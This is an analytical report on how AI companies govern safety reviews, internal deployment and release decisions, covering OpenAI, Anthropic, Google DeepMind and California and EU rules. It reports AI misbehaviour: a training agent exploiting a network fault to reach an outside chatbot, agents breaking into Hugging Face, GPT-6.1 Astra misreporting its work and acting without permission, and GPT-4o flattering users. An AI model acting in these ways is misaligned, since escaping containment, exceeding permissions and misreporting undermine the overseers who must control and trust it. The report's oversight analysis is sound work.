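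A useful report on agents could fit on one page. It would show how many agents can delete production data, how many run with approvals switched off, how many temporary exceptions are past their end date, and how long it took to halt an agent and restore a backup in the latest test. It would also name whoever accepted each remaining risk. Most directors could understand these figures and see whether they were getting worse.

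Matera also recommends watching for signs that monitoring itself has failed, such as a gap between what a system reports and what regulators or whistleblowers say. If a firm's monitors show no problems while customers complain about missing records, the board should question the monitors.

More reporting can also cause directors to miss a clear warning among hundreds of pages of routine updates. And a technology chief who wants agents launched quickly may describe their access too favourably. The report should therefore come from someone with no adoption goal to meet, such as the internal auditor, and directors should occasionally pay an outsider to check it against the live permissions. That outsider must understand agents and credentials but need not sit on the board.

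## Safety review and release decisions at AI companies

AI companies decide more than once how much a new model may access before any customer can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in an isolated environment. Employees then use it for real work outside that environment, which OpenAI calls internal deployment. Finally, OpenAI releases the model to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

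### Research and staff use

OpenAI relies mainly on isolation during research because it doesn't yet trust training to keep a model from doing harm. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, adds that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of ability makes models more complex in ways that are hard to foresee. It was still working on a framework to make this regular practice.

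OpenAI can also halt a model during research, using a central system that now cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but somebody has to give the order first. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work, 日本時事新聞 reports. Either the alert didn't count as severe under the 30-minute rule OpenAI announced in August, or the rule wasn't yet in force, or staff took longer than it allowed.

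When employees start using a model, it gains far more access, including to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. A mistake at this stage could damage the systems OpenAI uses to build and monitor its next models, so the harm may spread further than it would at most customers.

Before that happens, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays records of past coding sessions to see how the new model tends to behave. Employees who use the company's coding agent, Codex, must normally keep an automatic reviewer turned on, which judges risky actions and sends them back to the employee. OpenAI monitors all staff use of its most advanced models and looks especially for agents that send confidential data to unauthorised recipients.

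Tests run before employees use a model can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that the company withdrew from employees after it failed in ways the existing tests did not cover. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. It concludes that releasing a model gradually is valuable, which is reasonable because some failures appear only in real work. But this makes the first weeks of staff use part of the test, so a company that accepts the argument should keep the model's permissions narrow until those weeks are over.

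### Who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, gives the main reviewing role to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company. The group recommends safeguards, but executives approve or reject the recommendation, so the group can't block a release by itself. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. In 日本時事新聞's account of the November document, the group may examine a decision at any stage, which is a weaker power than having to approve every decision. The account doesn't identify anyone who must sign off on staff use.

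In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal duties in California and the European Union. It requires the company to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. OpenAI may not deploy a model whose risk it considers unacceptable. The framework does not name a person who accepts the risk, and it refers to an appendix of the older framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, points out that the older framework still describes the company as it was before that change.

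The restructuring formally strengthened OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no resistance. Its requests for more information had also delayed other models.

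This is the clearest public sign that somebody other than OpenAI's executives has delayed a model. Kolter was describing his own committee, but he did so in court. The public record doesn't show which models he meant or what worried the committee. The significance of two formal delays also depends on how many models the committee examined, since two would be half of four models but only 5% of forty.

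The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. As of September, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to appoint a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and had about a month left to do so. It is also not known whether anyone told the committee about OpenAI's earlier containment failures before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The *Frontier Governance Framework* requires staff to bring material changes in the framework to the committee, but it does not list any incidents or test results that they must report to it.

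In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which judged whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two sides agree that separate leads handle subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says all of them report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks. Jain might, if the leads tell her enough, but a similar division of knowledge had just let agents cooperate for weeks while each group of staff saw only part of what they were doing.

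Anthropic's rules for safety review and release are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside party checks once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains its decisions to proceed. The report also covers models used only by employees, if Anthropic decides they add significant risk beyond that of its public models.

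Anthropic's board does not routinely approve releases, but it must approve a Risk Report if the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that this would add little to the risk other developers already create. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors, must approve the report too. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also require the board to sign off on any model above a certain level of ability, which they consider an improvement that would take little effort.

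The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires staff to prepare a safety case when a model reaches a level of ability that could lead to severe harm. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. Google DeepMind extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework does not explicitly assign any decision to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

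| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before staff use | Yes, for its most advanced models | In Risk Reports, if Anthropic judges the added risk significant | For large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research |
| Who decides on release | Executives, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Management | An internal governance body |
| Who else can block it | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Trust, if the decision relies on comparative risk | Not stated |
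| What reaches the board | Oversight of decisions, and material changes to the framework | Risk Reports that rely on comparative risk | Not stated |

### Two earlier releases

A company can bypass a safety board even when the board has formal power over releases. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases, but it could refuse only those submitted to it. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, The New York Times reported in 2024. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

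Before OpenAI released an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, according to the company's account the following month. OpenAI released the update anyway because its formal tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. The testers could not block the release and had no measurements to support their concern. The update turned out to flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and conceded that it had made the wrong call.

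### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI's reviewers did have measurements of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers raised concerns about it during internal testing. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, and OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. But it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

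Together these faults would weaken several controls in a firm that used the model. An approval step depends on the agent stopping to ask, unless the software around it forces a stop. An engineer who checks the work afterwards often starts from the agent's description of it. A narrow credential would still limit the agent's access, because it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

Jain explained the decision to the press, saying the model was too deceptive and too willing to exceed its instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Neither Ray nor Zeff reports who made the final decision, how close the model came to passing, or whether any executive wanted to release it anyway.

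The commercial cost is equally unclear. OpenAI gave up a stronger product that was days or weeks from launch, and lost some of the value of the computing power used to develop it. It said it would instead improve the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released in November, so OpenAI went without a new top model for two months at most. Shelving the model may also have cost less than usual, because several states were already investigating the company over the Hugging Face incident.

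Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a previous Astra model was the first to reach the level the company calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, such a model needs safeguards even while it is in development.

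The framework didn't specify those safeguards. OpenAI had admitted in August that its rules, written largely in 2023, were out of date for models that could hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had intended to add the safeguards before any model became that capable, but a model reached that level first, Not For Private Gain notes. OpenAI therefore chose the safeguards when the model was already finished or nearly so. Reviewers in that position have trouble telling whether the model meets the standard or somebody adjusted the standard to suit it. OpenAI deserves some credit for declaring the threshold crossed, since doing so brought it extra work and public alarm.

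### Anthropic's commitments and delays

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was the first framework of its kind. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The February 2026 version removed this language. Some of the strictest measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow if other companies don't. Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

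Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic gave two reasons for changing its policy. The first was that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers might take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that the firm also thinks its own lead is good for everyone. The second was that the old policy discouraged honesty, because a company that must pause or pay for expensive safeguards when it declares a model dangerous has a reason not to do so.

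Events that month lend the second reason some support. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail, in writing, how it had dealt with the danger that a model might pursue goals of its own. Two weeks later, just as Anthropic's models were getting close to the threshold, the new policy replaced it with a higher one and dropped the obligation. Anthropic didn't stop examining the danger, as it had by then promised separate reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

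Barkett and colleagues treat loosening a policy in response to competition as a sign of drift. Anthropic loosened its policy and cited competitors, but some later changes tightened it. In April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, and it required regular briefings for the Trust. Anthropic's policy record for 2026 is therefore not a clear case of either drift or learning.

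Williams and Freund disliked the removal of the pause commitment at first but later came to a more positive view. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because an escape clause already let it relax its rules if a rival was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep. However, they object that without a public promise, a company has less to lose by releasing a dangerous model. Breaking its own commitment invites a scandal, whereas admitting high risk in a report and then justifying the release will get less attention.

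No specific accident prompted the February change, which spared Anthropic a possible future cost. The policy originally required the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust, so the directors presumably approved it.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, to allow work on security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes models more capable.

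Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it rested on a general judgement that Anthropic's security and alignment work needed more time, not on a failed test like those of GPT-6.1 Astra. He announced the delay without describing a vote by the board or the Trust. It is hard to estimate how much Anthropic gave up, because smaller-scale research continued and a pause on new models doesn't take existing ones off sale. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

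The November delay nonetheless weakens the February argument a little. Anthropic had argued that restraint by one company could be self-defeating, then delayed a launch before its competitors had agreed to do the same. The argument and the delay are compatible if waiting six weeks gives up much less of the advantage of launching first than an open-ended pause would.

### What outside reviewers can see

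A developer's account of its own risks is more credible if an outsider has checked it. In October, METR, which also covered four AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

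When a company decides whether to release its next model, it matters whether safeguards or limited ability keep the risk from its current model low. Safeguards may continue to work as models improve, but each improvement removes some of the protection that limited ability provides. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

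Anthropic showed METR examples that it withheld from the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't examine the examples, so they have to trust METR, but METR had little reason to invent a criticism of a company that had given it access. The episode also shows that the public version of a Risk Report can make monitoring look better than it does to a reviewer who sees more of the evidence.

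Anthropic still controls much of this process. Its policy requires outside review only when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the model's report. Williams and Freund describe that capability threshold as very high. Anthropic has argued that no well-established organisations exist to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create some by promising to work with them, and that until then it will be "grading its own homework". The Trust's new power to request a review could reduce this problem if the Trust uses it against management's wishes.

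OpenAI has gone further by bringing outsiders into the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four research groups, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even an assessor with full access would advise on a release but have no vote on it.

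### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied to these reviews since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also describe their internal governance, explain material changes to the framework within 30 days, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

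SB 53 is unusual in covering internal use as well as public release. Developers must assess the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent their oversight, and they normally send the state a summary of these assessments every three months. The public doesn't receive the summaries. OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model might circumvent oversight. OpenAI (2026) says its older framework remains the foundation of its approach, and Not For Private Gain notes that the older framework does apply to internal models.

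SB 53 addresses disasters. OpenAI's framework gives examples of severe harm such as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that deleted a customer's database would cause far less harm than that, as did every deletion at firms such as PocketOS and Replit. The law therefore gives a developer little reason to ask whether its agent's default permissions are too broad for ordinary customers.

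The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Companies that sign must write a safety and security framework and give regulators a report on each of the most advanced models they put on the European market. They must also divide responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking the risks, and give enough resources to the people responsible. OpenAI reviews at least every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. It must also reassess the risk if it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting that risk no longer hold, for instance after a serious incident.

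OpenAI OpCo is responsible for OpenAI's compliance with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland for its compliance with the EU code. OpenAI Ireland's board oversees the risks "for EU purposes", but the framework doesn't explain whether that board can stop a release or a test in the United States. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires a named chief executive to certify each year that the controls work, which the SEC does require of brokers.

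Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks can also lead them to promise less. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer framework a weaker version of the older one. For example, the older framework commits OpenAI to work with outside evaluators, while under the newer one OpenAI only "may" seek their input. Anthropic has also published a separate framework to meet its legal duties. As a result, regulators may be able to enforce only the more modest promises. A company could defend keeping separate frameworks as ordinary caution, since it makes sense to experiment with ambitious rules before accepting fines for breaking them.

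The fines are small compared with the revenue a company could lose by delaying a release. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue loses 1% of its daily revenue for as long as it holds back a new model. That is about $274,000 a day, so the maximum fine for one violation equals less than four days of delay. A company that cared only about money would pay the fine rather than accept a longer delay. In practice, an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt its reputation more than the fine would hurt its finances.

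### Whether employed reviewers can say no

A developer's own staff can sometimes stop a release. OpenAI's researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company gave up the finished model shortly before its launch. Critics of self-regulation are therefore wrong, at least in the simplest form of their argument, that staff can't refuse a release because the company pays them, sets the launch date and can overrule them.

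A narrower claim may still be true: reviewers can't block a release when executives are determined to go ahead. The 2026 delays don't test this claim, because nobody has reported that executives at either company opposed them. OpenAI did launch GPT-4o despite reviewers' doubts, but those doubts were vague and the company has since tightened its rules, so the case is only moderate evidence about what would happen now.

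The kind of danger probably matters too. GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work and ignored the limits of its task. Customers would have noticed these faults, so OpenAI's safety staff and sales staff had similar reasons to dislike the model. Reviewers would have a harder time with a model that customers love and that mainly endangers other people, or with an internal test that no customer sees. OpenAI's staff faced something like the second case in June, when they advised that the hacking test could continue.

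Employees who object during internal review have growing protection, which helps them to be heard but doesn't give them a vote on the release. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who assess catastrophic risks and report a serious danger. In February Anthropic expanded its internal channels for reporting breaches of its policy and let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. 日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and that the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

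A second objection is that a delay decided by executives lasts only as long as they want it to. Anthropic's policy has stated since April that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which leaves it equally free to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. No published account mentions anyone outside the company who had to approve the restart.

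A company should end a pause once it has fixed the problem, but it is a weakness that the executives who can end the pause also judge whether the problem is fixed. Anthropic's training delay has a minimum length but no published test that the company must pass before it starts training. Anthropic will end its pause on releases when it decides its filters are good enough. Outsiders could judge both decisions better if Anthropic had stated in advance what result would justify going ahead and who would check it.

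OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to an authority that executives can't overrule, because its power rests on agreements with two states. But it is also the review body whose decisions the public knows least about. The public would learn more about whether reviewers can block a release from a yearly count of the models the committee reviewed, the objections staff raised and the times executives rejected their advice than from another announced delay. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't require such a count.
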